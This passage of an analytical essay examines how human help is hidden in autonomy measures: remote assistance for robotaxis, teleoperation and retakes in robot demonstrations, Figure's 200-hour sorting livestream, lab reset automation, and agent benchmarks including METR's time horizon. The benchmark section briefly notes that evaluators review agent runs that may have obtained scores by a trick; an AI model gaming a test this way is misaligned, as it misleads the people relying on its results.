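The companies had all assured Markey that their driving systems would reject unsafe advice, but his office sees the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. Two other questions in the report are whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas, but this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

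The case suggests a limit to the companies' assurance. A driving system can check a suggested path against its own sensors and wait if a cyclist is in the way. It is harder for the system to check a remote adviser's answer when it sent the question because its own reading of the scene was uncertain, and remote advice may have the most influence in those cases.

The case also complicates the use of interventions as a measure of what a machine cannot do. The agent's answer was an intervention because it changed what the car did, but the car would have done better without it, at least while the bus was there.

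### Whether advisers share in the driving

Koopman thinks the companies distinguish too sharply between driving and assisting. He cites a remote assistant in San Francisco who told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way. Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter a junction on red is normally the driver. He would probably describe all current remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle as "driving".

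At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified that the vehicle is always in charge of the dynamic driving task. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. Watching the road is part of the task, he argues, so a person who reports the colour of a light has performed some of it. He suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for the tens of seconds in which it waits for help, and as Level 4 again afterwards.

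The industry replies that the vehicle's system makes the final decision. Guidance published in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of self-driving companies, lets a remote assistant offer information or advice but not perform the driving task. Under the guidance, the vehicle's system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Waymo adds that its vehicles' requests for help are not designed for avoiding collisions, which the system does itself in real time. In 2025 the auditing company TÜV SÜD checked, at Waymo's request, whether its agents' work met the definition of remote assistance, and confirmed that it followed the guidance. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the distinction by comparing Waymo's agents to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them.

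Koopman is right that advisers can contribute to a crash, as the red-light and school-bus cases show. But Level 2 is an odd label for their role, because a Level 2 driver has to supervise constantly, while a Waymo agent answers one question and leaves. The audit tested Waymo's practice against the definition that Koopman rejects, so it does not settle the dispute. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, points out that the law has not settled who the driver is when someone advises and moves a vehicle from a distance.

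Koopman and the journalist Junko Yoshida have since proposed replacing the two categories with six roles, which Koopman lists in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* as operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. Using these roles to measure autonomy is more useful than arguing over the word "driver". The agent in Austin seems to have acted as a decider. If so, a count of deciders' answers would include that case, whatever the law calls the agent.

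### How much attention 70 agents can give

Waymo has not published how often its vehicles request help, but the number of agents on duty limits how much help they can give. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Its 3,000 vehicles drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

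3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 vehicles per agent

70 agents × 10,080 minutes in a week = 705,600 agent-minutes a week

705,600 agent-minutes ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 agent-minutes per ride

The 1.8 minutes is an upper limit because it assumes that every agent works on requests throughout every shift, with no breaks or waiting. In practice, some of the 70 agents belong to Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles collisions, the police and towing. The figure also has to cover help for cars driving empty to a passenger or a depot. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger.

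The ratio of 43 cars per agent counts all 3,000 cars, which are not all on the road at once. Agents do not monitor cars between requests, so the ratio does not measure how many cars each agent watches. If the cars average 15 mph, an assumption for illustration, the 4 million miles they drive each week take about 267,000 hours. That would put about 1,600 cars in motion at any moment, or 23 per agent.

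None of this limits the number of requests. The 70 agents could handle 1.8 requests per ride if each took 60 seconds of an agent's time, and more than 10 per ride, or about one a mile, if each took 10 seconds. Requests that the car resolves before an agent starts on them take none of an agent's time, so there could be any number of those. The staffing figures rule out a service in which somebody drives each car remotely, but not one in which agents give frequent, brief help.

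In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, disclosed that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. The company also confirmed that a session began about every four to five miles. The two figures are consistent, although the first makes the cars sound much more independent. At 15 mph, five miles take 20 minutes, so one 36-second session in that distance would amount to 3 percent of the time.

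Koopman recalls that people treated the news about Cruise as something of a scandal, and thinks they should not have, because other companies also rely on remote staff. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service, but its numbers are still useful for comparison with Waymo's. At Cruise's rate of one request every five miles, Waymo would have received 800,000 requests a week, or two per ride, and its 70 agents could have spent up to 53 seconds on each. Waymo therefore had enough staff to help its cars as often as Cruise did, but this isn't evidence that it did so, particularly as it reports a falling rate and a company needs spare agents for emergencies.

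Averages hide surges in remote assistance during emergencies. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars in the city sent a "concentrated spike" of requests to remote staff, The Spokesman-Review reported. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes check with an agent first. Such an evening would barely change a weekly average of agent-minutes per ride, although it may be when the service depends on people most.

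The February ratios are also out of date. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November. At 43 vehicles per agent, that fleet would need about 105 agents. With a staff of 70, each agent would cover about 64 vehicles. Without a new staffing figure, we cannot tell whether the cars have become less dependent on remote help since February.

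### Monitors, observers and following cars

Tesla told Senator Markey that it had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. Its incident reports show safety monitors in cars there as late as March 2026. Each monitor covered one car, whereas Waymo had one remote agent for every 43 vehicles. Takeovers per mile would not reflect this difference in labour.

Taking the monitor out of the car does not always remove the labour. When Tesla began to offer some rides in Austin without a monitor on board in January 2026, company cars followed some of the robotaxis. It would be true to say that there was "nobody in the car", but a person nearby still had the job of watching it. A following car also costs more than an on-board monitor because it requires a second vehicle.

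Standby staff can also affect how often a car gets other help. A monitor may call for remote support before the driving system does, as in the two Tesla crashes. A monitor may also deal alone with a small problem, such as a door a passenger left open, that would otherwise lead to a remote request or a stranded car. Request rates from cars with and without monitors are therefore not directly comparable.

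Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat that May at the request of Paccar, the truck manufacturer. Aurora said the observer would not drive. If so, the trucks needed no more interventions than before, but every trip again had a paid person in the cab.

Before the launch, Aurora reported its progress to investors with an Autonomy Performance Indicator, the percentage of miles that its trucks drove without needing support on trips representative of its commercial work. Aurora counted miles driven with remote assistance as miles without support. It also counted miles on which a person had helped if it concluded afterwards, partly from simulation, that its system had not required the help.

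The second exclusion has the same weakness as the replay of takeovers for California's disengagement reports. Under the first, the score doesn't depend on how much advice a truck receives, so a truck that used remote advice ten times between Dallas and Houston could still score 100 percent. The indicator is a reasonable way to find out how often somebody would have to be physically present, which is the most expensive kind of help for a truck on a remote highway, but it is a poor measure of how much of the work the truck does by itself.

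### Recovery on the road

If remote help fails, somebody has to go to the vehicle. Waymo tells passengers on its help pages that it will send roadside assistance if necessary when a car pulls over or stops in the road. Motional may send field staff if its agents cannot resolve a problem remotely. During the San Francisco power cut, residents shared pictures of flatbed trucks carrying robotaxis away.

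Visits by recovery crews are probably rare compared with remote requests, but each takes far longer. Counting interventions therefore understates the burden of these visits, even ignoring the crew's travel and any time the car blocks a lane.

The person who moves a driverless car may not work for the company that operates it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat of a Waymo car. With Waymo staff talking to him, he took nearly a minute more to switch off the autonomous mode and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. A measure based on the company's payroll would not include the time of the officer, who had more urgent things to do.

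Remote and local help can also overlap. After a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited until the police arrived, according to the NTSB. Depending on the rule, this counts as one piece of advice, one emergency response or, because nobody took over the driving, no intervention.

### Drives without a takeover

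Some of the most widely shared autonomy claims come from cars that are not driverless. An owner supervises a driver-assistance system throughout a long journey, then reports that there were no interventions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is such a system and, despite its name, requires constant human supervision. Koopman notes that automated driving did not handle even a single drive across the United States until early 2026.

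Such a drive is an achievement for the software. But the driver is on standby for the entire trip, ready to prevent a crash within a second, so the drive takes about as much human attention per mile as ordinary driving. The driver also decides which actions to report as interventions, and a driver hoping to report none may not count pressing the accelerator when the car hesitates or parking at a charging station.

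A single trip without a takeover is also weak evidence that takeovers are rare. A coast-to-coast drive is roughly 2,700 miles. If takeovers occur at random, on average once every 900 miles, the expected number on that drive is three, and the probability of none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. If a hundred owners made the drive with such software, about five could truthfully report no takeovers. A reader would also need the results of the other 95 trips to estimate the takeover rate.

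## Remote control, resets and retakes in robot demonstrations

A company filming a robot can repeat a task for a week and publish only the best thirty seconds, whereas a driver who posts a coast-to-coast trip without takeovers has at least completed the whole trip. The company can also keep anyone who steers the robot or resets the scene between attempts off camera. Viewers can see what the robot did, but they usually have to rely on the company's account of how much people helped.

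### What a robot video leaves open

A robot's movements in a demonstration video can come from three sources. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly, often with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. In a scripted demonstration, the robot replays movements that engineers programmed or recorded in advance. With a learned policy, a neural network computes the movements from camera images, usually after training on examples people provided. A company can also combine these, for instance by using a learned policy while the robot carries a cup across the room and teleoperation while it puts the cup on the shelf.

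A film of a robot folding a shirt may look the same whether the robot is acting autonomously, following a script or being controlled by a remote operator. Moving the shirt helps to expose a script, because the robot will then grasp where the shirt used to be, but it doesn't expose an operator, who can see where the shirt has gone.

A single cut in the film can hide a reset, such as someone taking a cup out of a cupboard so that the robot can put it away again. Speeding up the film hides hesitation. At four times the real speed, a two-minute attempt lasts 30 seconds, and a five-second pause is barely noticeable.

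Retakes can hide how often a robot fails. Suppose a robot has a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt. Over ten takes, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The company can then publish a successful take without cuts, an operator or changes of speed, and viewers still won't know that the robot usually fails.

The setting also matters, because a robot that has trained for weeks with the same cups in the same kitchen may fail in another kitchen.

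A company that wanted to settle these questions could do so cheaply:

| What viewers want to know | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Is the robot following a script? | Let a visitor move the object during the task |
| Is a remote operator controlling it? | Cut all its network and radio links and keep filming |
| Who resets the scene? | Keep the whole room in view between attempts |
| How many takes were there? | Announce the number in advance and publish them all |
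| Does the robot know the setting? | Let an outsider choose the room and the objects |
| Is the film at normal speed? | Keep a clock with a second hand in view |

A robot that keeps working without a network connection has no remote operator, but one that stops doesn't necessarily have one, because its policy may be running on a server elsewhere.

Even a film that passes all these tests shows only one task. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, warns in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid robot dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can. He thinks some start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money.

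### Open and suspected remote control

1X, which makes a home robot called NEO, has been fairly open about teleoperation. When it began taking orders in October 2025, it offered owners sessions in which an employee would control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. The owner gets a loaded dishwasher with or without an operator, so a count of completed chores would not show when 1X had to pay somebody to load it and a stranger was looking around the kitchen through the robot's cameras.

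Viewers have had to guess whether Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, was being controlled remotely. Fortune (2025) describes an Optimus handing out bottles of water at a Miami event called "Autonomy Visualized". The robot knocked some bottles off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. The hand movement resembled that of a remote operator pulling off a headset.

The suspicion of remote control is reasonable, particularly since an operator who had stopped steering would also explain the fall. But a human-looking gesture is weaker evidence than it seems. A policy trained on recordings of people can pick up their habits, including ones that serve no purpose for a robot, so the film is consistent with either remote control or a learned policy.

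### Two hundred hours of sorting packages

In May 2026, the Californian company Figure AI held a demonstration that avoided several of these problems. Scott Walter, an industrial automation veteran, had argued that humanoid robots would have "limited utility" until they could match human speed and work an eight-hour shift without intervention. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, promised a livestream for the next day, according to Glitchwire (2026).

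The robots had to pick up small packages, find the barcode and place each package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. One Figure 03 robot worked while two others waited on chargers. Figure continued the demonstration past eight hours and eventually ran it for 200. In that time the robots processed 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*.

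200 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 249,560 packages ≈ 2.9 seconds per package

This average includes the time lost when robots changed places. People take around three seconds per package, so the robots matched human speed, at least as measured by the package counter.

A livestream is better evidence than an edited clip because, if it really is live, it rules out retakes and changes of speed. In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, a hobbyist's notes from watching the stream, Timm (2026) at first remarked that in Figure's place he would have recorded it beforehand to avoid surprises, but he partly withdrew this as the robots neared 24 hours. Figure had also announced the stream in advance, so it could not discard a bad start without viewers noticing.

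Figure could still choose when to stop. If a robot had broken down in the twelfth hour, the company could have reported a successful eight-hour shift. At around 110 hours it said it would not stop until "robot failure", according to The Rundown Robotics. Following that rule would have removed the choice and shown how long the robots could last. But the run ended at 200 hours with no failures, by Adcock's account, so Figure must have either stopped for another reason or not counted whatever ended the run as a failure.

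Some viewers suspected teleoperation here too, because the robots sometimes raised a hand towards their heads, as an operator adjusting a headset might. In Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Adcock says there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that the software ran entirely on the robots. By his account, a robot lifts its left hand out of the way whenever it turns left to fetch packages. Anyone can check the recording for this pattern, which would fit a learned habit better than an operator's movement but wouldn't rule out remote control at other moments.

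The public has to rely on Adcock for the rest, and his claims have not always matched his customers' accounts. In February 2025 he said that a "fleet" of Figure robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a single Figure robot had only practised moving parts in the body shop during off-hours. When the work moved into production hours, there was still only one robot. This discrepancy is a good reason to want an outside observer present, though it doesn't show that Adcock was wrong about the livestream.

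### What "zero failures" left out

Adcock announced "zero failures" after the first day without defining "failure". His other statements suggest that he meant an interruption of the whole operation. He explained that if a robot gets stuck, its software triggers an automatic reset, which viewers would "occasionally see". If a robot develops a hardware or software fault, it walks off for maintenance and another takes its place. A robot could therefore get stuck, or break down badly enough to need repair, without counting as a failure.

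Others then repeated the claim in different words. Human Progress, quoting the news site Interesting Engineering, says the robots finished without "a single hardware failure". This wording is narrower in that it allows for software faults, but broader in that a robot that left with a broken hand would presumably count as a failure.

The clearest definition of failure came from outside the company, from Polymarket, a betting site that needed a rule to settle bets on how long the robots would last. According to Polymarket Explorer's *How long will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure?*, a failure meant two consecutive minutes in which the package counter did not rise. Anybody watching the stream could check this, whereas they could not check a claim of "zero failures". But shorter stops did not count, and at their average speed the robots handled about 41 packages in two minutes. A robot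 that froze for a minute and a half out of every ten minutes would never have failed under this rule, despite being idle 15 percent of the time.

The table compares the two approaches. The middle column follows from Adcock's statements, since he published no rule.

| Event | Figure | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Package lands with the barcode facing the wrong way | Apparently not a failure | Not a failure |
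| Robot knocks a package to the floor | Apparently not a failure | Not a failure |
| Robot gets stuck and resets itself | Not a failure | Failure only if the counter stops for two minutes |
| Faulty robot leaves and another takes over | Apparently not a failure | Failure only if the counter stops for two minutes |
| Person frees a stuck robot within a minute | Would contradict Figure's claim of no human involvement | Not a failure |

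Under Polymarket's rule, a person could have helped the robots all day, as long as the help was quick. The rule measures whether packages keep moving, which is useful to a warehouse manager who only cares about output, but it doesn't measure the robots' autonomy.

The mistakes in the first two rows did happen. Timm saw many boxes with the label facing sideways and a soft package falling off the belt. Ayanna Howard, roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, also noticed misplaced barcodes and a package knocked off the conveyor, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She was impressed that the run appeared to last so long without a failure, but thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics work.

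Nobody has published a count of the misplaced packages. Adcock told Bloomberg that the company aimed to turn 90 percent of packages correctly for the barcode scanner. At that rate, the robots would have misplaced one package in ten, or about 25,000 over the whole run. The claim of "zero failures" could still be true, because "failure" was not defined.

In a real warehouse, someone would have to deal with packages that landed wrong, by hand or with another machine. The conveyor in Figure's demonstration was a loop, so those packages came back for another try without anyone handling them. This removed most of the rework that the same error rate would cause elsewhere. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, told Business Insider that the same packages went round repeatedly, and he saw the run as a test of reliability rather than of realistic output.

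### Help without teleoperation

If Adcock is right that there was no teleoperation, no person moved the robots' arms from a distance. This is a narrower claim than "no human help", because people can help a robot in many ways without operating its controls.

Maintenance is the most obvious human work that Figure leaves out. A robot that walks off with a fault has to be repaired before it can return, and Figure has not said that robots do the repairs. On the second day, Timm noticed that the company had replaced a robot nicknamed Frank with one called Rose, and he could find no explanation. The ALFUS levels also left out mechanics, so the omission has a precedent, but a buyer still has to pay for their work.

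The 200 hours are the running time of one workplace, with three robots assigned to it at a time. If three robots had shared the work equally, each would have sorted packages for about 67 hours and spent the rest of the time charging or waiting. Viewers named the first day's three robots Bob, Frank and Gary. By the end, after the replacements, the three were Bob, Jim and Rose, according to heise online. Unless Figure moved the name tags, at least five robots took part.

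Figure says the robots managed these changes themselves. A robot with a low battery signalled for a replacement, walked to a wireless charger and let the next one take over. Adcock put the battery life at four hours, which would mean about 50 changes in 200 hours. Timm saw changes every hour on the first day and suspected that the robots also needed to cool down. The automatic changes are a real achievement, because otherwise a person would have had to stay on hand to swap batteries every few hours.

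Picking up packages from the floor is harder to classify. A person who puts one back on the belt changes the robots' surroundings, but only slightly. Control of the belt could matter more. *Tesla Robot RIVAL Livestream*, a hobby video about the first eight hours, points out that the flow of packages stopped while one robot was resetting itself, and raises the question of what controlled the feed. If a sensor paused the belt, that was part of the machine, but if a person paused it to give the robot time, that was an intervention, even though "no teleoperation" remains true.

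Hurst responded to the livestream with "Congratulations. We did that two years ago", referring to his company's Digit robots, which work for paying customers. As a competitor, he has a reason to play down the run. Still, work at a customer's site has an advantage as evidence, because the customer can see how often the supplier's staff turn up.

### What a race in Beijing charged for human control

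Contest organisers can ban human operators, run separate contests for robots with and without them, or penalise robots that use them. The organisers of a half marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing in April 2026 let teams control their robots remotely, but multiplied those robots' times by 1.2.

The price decided the race. The fastest remote-controlled robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, and the fastest autonomous one in 50:26.

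48:19 × 1.2 ≈ 57:59

So the autonomous robot won by more than seven and a half minutes, although it had crossed the line about two minutes later. To see how much the result depends on the factor, we can calculate where the two robots would tie:

50:26 ÷ 48:19 ≈ 1.044

The autonomous robot wins with any time penalty above 4.4 percent, so the organisers could have cut the penalty for remote control from 20 to 5 percent without changing the winner. A 4 percent penalty would have given the remote-controlled robot a time of 50:15 and a narrow win, but 5 percent would have put it at 50:44, behind the autonomous robot.

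Whether the penalty factor of 1.2 was fair depends on its purpose. If it was meant to cancel the advantage of having an operator, the organisers would need to measure that advantage, which they could do by having several robots run the course with and without an operator. If an operator typically saved 5 percent of the time, a factor of about 1.05 would be fair, and 1.2 would penalise teams far more than the operator had helped them. The gap between the two fastest finishers doesn't measure this advantage, because it also reflects luck and differences in the robots' legs, motors and batteries.

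The factor could instead be a way for the organisers to encourage a technology. In that case it doesn't have to be based on a measurement, and only has to be large enough for teams to risk running without an operator. I have no objection to that as a competition rule, but the adjusted time then doesn't measure anything. No robot ran the course in 57:59, and it would be wrong to put that time in a chart of how fast robots run.

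A third possibility is to set the time penalty according to the operator's labour. A multiplier does this fairly well because the penalty grows with the length of the run. It added 9 minutes and 40 seconds to the remote-controlled robot's time, and would have added 36 minutes to a three-hour run. But with a single multiplier, a team whose operator corrected the robot once at a sharp bend would be penalised at the same rate as one whose operator steered throughout. A penalty for each minute of control would fix this, although somebody would have to log the minutes.

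The Beijing rule did less harm than most hidden choices because the raw times and the factor are both public. Readers who think 1.2 is too high can apply a different number, but they can't adjust a claim of "zero failures" in this way.

### Resets in the laboratory

To test a policy, a researcher typically watches the robot attempt a task, records whether it succeeded, and resets the scene by putting the objects back for the next attempt. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of one policy and its rivals that took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour, or roughly two and a half minutes per trial. The resulting success rates describe what the robot did by itself during each attempt and do not account for this labour.

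AutoEval automates the scoring and resetting of robot trials. A robot arm attempts a task, such as opening a drawer. An image-recognition model then determines from a camera picture whether the drawer is open, and a second policy closes it. Another model checks that the reset worked, and the system repeats the reset if it didn't. If the arm's motors fail, the software restarts them. The system messages a person on call only when repeated attempts fail.

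In one 24-hour test, the system ran about 850 trials and needed a person three times, an average of once every eight hours, or about every 283 trials. Each time, the person had to put the objects back in place, perhaps lift an arm that had collapsed on the table, and press a button to resume.

Zhou and colleagues also estimate what these interventions cost. They assume that each takes one minute of work, which makes three minutes a day. The robot loses far more time, because it has to wait for somebody to come. They assume that people respond within 30 minutes by day and 8 hours at night, and conclude that about 19 of the 24 hours remain usable. The number works out if a breakdown at a random point in an eight-hour night waits four hours, on average, until morning:

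average wait = ⅔ × 0.5 hours + ⅓ × 4 hours ≈ 1.67 hours

usable time = 24 hours − 3 × 1.67 hours ≈ 19 hours

The three resets therefore took three minutes of human time and five hours of robot time. A laboratory could recover most of the five hours by keeping someone in the building overnight, but would have to pay that person for eight hours on standby to do a few minutes of work.

The same number of trials would take a person about 16 hours by hand, so Zhou and colleagues report that AutoEval reduces human time by more than 99 percent. This figure leaves out the preparation for each new task, when people have to collect about 1,000 example images by teleoperating the robot and demonstrate the reset around 100 times. Zhou and colleagues put this work at one to three hours. If we add three hours to the first day, that day's saving falls to about 81 percent. The total saving would pass 99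 percent after 28 days of testing on the same task, or after 10 days if the preparation took only one hour. AutoEval still saves a great deal of work, but the 99 percent figure applies to a laboratory that keeps testing the same few tasks.

AutoEval also left some trials out of the robots' scores. When a motor failed, usually because the arm had hit something hard, AutoEval ran the trial again and reported only the attempts without motor failures. Such failures affected many of the trials in one batch of 50 that Zhou and colleagues analysed in detail. Rerunning a trial makes sense if the motor is to blame, and they describe their arm as rather cheap. But a policy that moves the arm clumsily will hit things more often, and it gets another try each time a motor fails.

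Zhou and colleagues reported these weaknesses themselves. They also reported that scores began to drift after about eight hours, apparently because the motors overheated, and that they now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. A reader can estimate what AutoEval would cost to run but can't do so for Figure's robots, even though three interventions in a day sounds worse than no failures in eight days.

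### When to correct a robot that is learning

People also intervene while robots are being trained, and their help changes what the robot does long afterwards. In one common method, the robot practises a task while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong. The software learns from both the robot's attempts and the person's corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually precise record of this, marking every action with a 1 if it came from a person and a 0 if it came from the robot. Such a log could be used to calculate the share of actions that were human, as well as the number of takeovers.

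Zhao and colleagues found that the quality of human help varies within a single task. In 20 recordings of people hanging up a decorative knot, people picked it up similarly each time, but their movements varied widely at the steps that required precision. A robot that only imitated them would learn their uncertainty too. They therefore designed their method to keep the robot close to the human example where people are consistent and to let it work out its own movements elsewhere. The method reached a 90 percent success rate in at most half the time a leading earlier method needed.

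The same number of corrections may thus help one robot much more than another. The timing of a correction also matters. Some of the methods that Zhao and colleagues review learn from the fact that a person stepped in, rather than from what the person then did. If the operator takes over at the first wobble, the robot learns to avoid wobbling, even if the wobble was harmless. It learns something different if the operator waits until the gripper is about to miss.

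The timing of takeovers also affected California's disengagement counts, but a laboratory can control it more easily because dropping a knot doesn't hurt anyone. The laboratory can specify in advance when operators should step in, such as after ten seconds without progress or when the robot is about to damage something, and when they should hand control back. If another laboratory followed the same procedure, a difference in the number of corrections would be more likely to come from the robots than from their operators.

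## Preparation, hints and retries in agent benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most agent benchmarks allow no human help during a run, so people do all their work before it starts or after it ends. Every agent tested this way has an intervention rate of zero, including agents that fail every task.

### The human work around one run

Suppose a benchmark tests whether an agent can find out why an online shop loses one order in fifty. An engineer doing this at a real company would have to ask a colleague where the orders are stored, get a password and check whether the shop can close for an hour. In a benchmark, people take care of all this before the agent starts.

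| Stage | What people do | What the agent doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the task | Describe the fault and define a successful repair | Work out what the client wants |
| Preparing files and access | Copy the shop's code and data to a sealed-off computer | Find the material and get permission to use it |
| Building the harness | Write the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions | Set up its own way of working |
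| Setting the budget | Limit the time and the amount of text the model can use | Judge whether the job is still worth the cost |
| Restarting | Relaunch runs that crashed | Recover from faults in its surroundings |
| Grading | Write an automatic test and look into doubtful passes | Convince anyone that the repair works |

The evaluation group METR describes most of these stages in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a harness and adjust it until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons. They then launch six independent runs of every task in a separate, larger test set. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks or tasks need fixing. Several people also review runs in which the agent may have obtained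 its score by a trick, and re-score them if necessary.

Tuning the harness on separate practice tasks stops the staff from fitting it to the test. But the tuning is still human work, and a company that wants the same performance on its own tasks may have to repeat it.

Limits on text and computing resources can also change a score. METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough text to work with, since an agent that runs out partway through looks the same in the results as one that couldn't do the task. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites an analysis of more than 200,000 runs in which the pass rate changed with the computing resources given to each run, even with the same model and harness.

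Restarting a run in an agent benchmark is equivalent to a reset. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 40, fails 50 and crashes on 10. If crashes count as failures, it scores 40 percent. If the evaluators drop the crashed runs, it scores about 44 percent. It gets the same score if they repeat those runs and it does as well on them as on the others.

As with the motor failures in AutoEval, the right choice depends on what caused the crash, which isn't always clear. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, two of the harnesses gave agents a different copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grading software used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component to suit the copy it had been given, and the grader then crashed. Counting those trials as failures penalizes the agent for a fault in the preparation.

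### METR's time horizon

METR uses its test set to calculate a model's time horizon, perhaps the most widely quoted measure of autonomy for AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the length of the task. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

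chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any β. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, the model would have a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task and an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task. METR also publishes the 80 percent horizon, which would be half an hour for this model.

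A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, according to METR, rather than how long a model ran unattended. METR also says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might take 30 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. An agent that ran unattended for eight hours without making progress would not raise its horizon. The longest Claude Code sessions ran for 45 minutes before stopping, but that is machine time and isn't comparable with METR's figures.

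METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

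### How the choice of tasks moves the horizon

METR's figures depend on which tasks it includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the test set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved the tests to different software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models had not changed. METR attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

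The update also made progress look faster, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, probably because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR calls this a natural consequence of updating the tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". It thinks the new set is better, and it may well be, but the old and new horizons don't measure quite the same thing.

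Long tasks are a particular problem because few people have done them. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates. A 27-hour horizon therefore depends largely on estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

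The statistical method affects the trend less than it affects individual models' horizons. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its calculations cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, varied the treatment of the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a ten-hour horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

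*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The preparation limits what a time horizon can predict about ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might be much quicker, but would also draw on conversations and habits nobody has written down.

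Agents do worse on work without this preparation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies found in their own work.

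Preparation is not the only difference behind that gap. Naam's METR-style horizons are extrapolated from a different capability index, and the companies' tasks and standards of success differ from METR's. But OpenAI reported that its own models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on the tasks in METR's original set, so the direction of the gap is credible.

### Freelance projects with a finished brief

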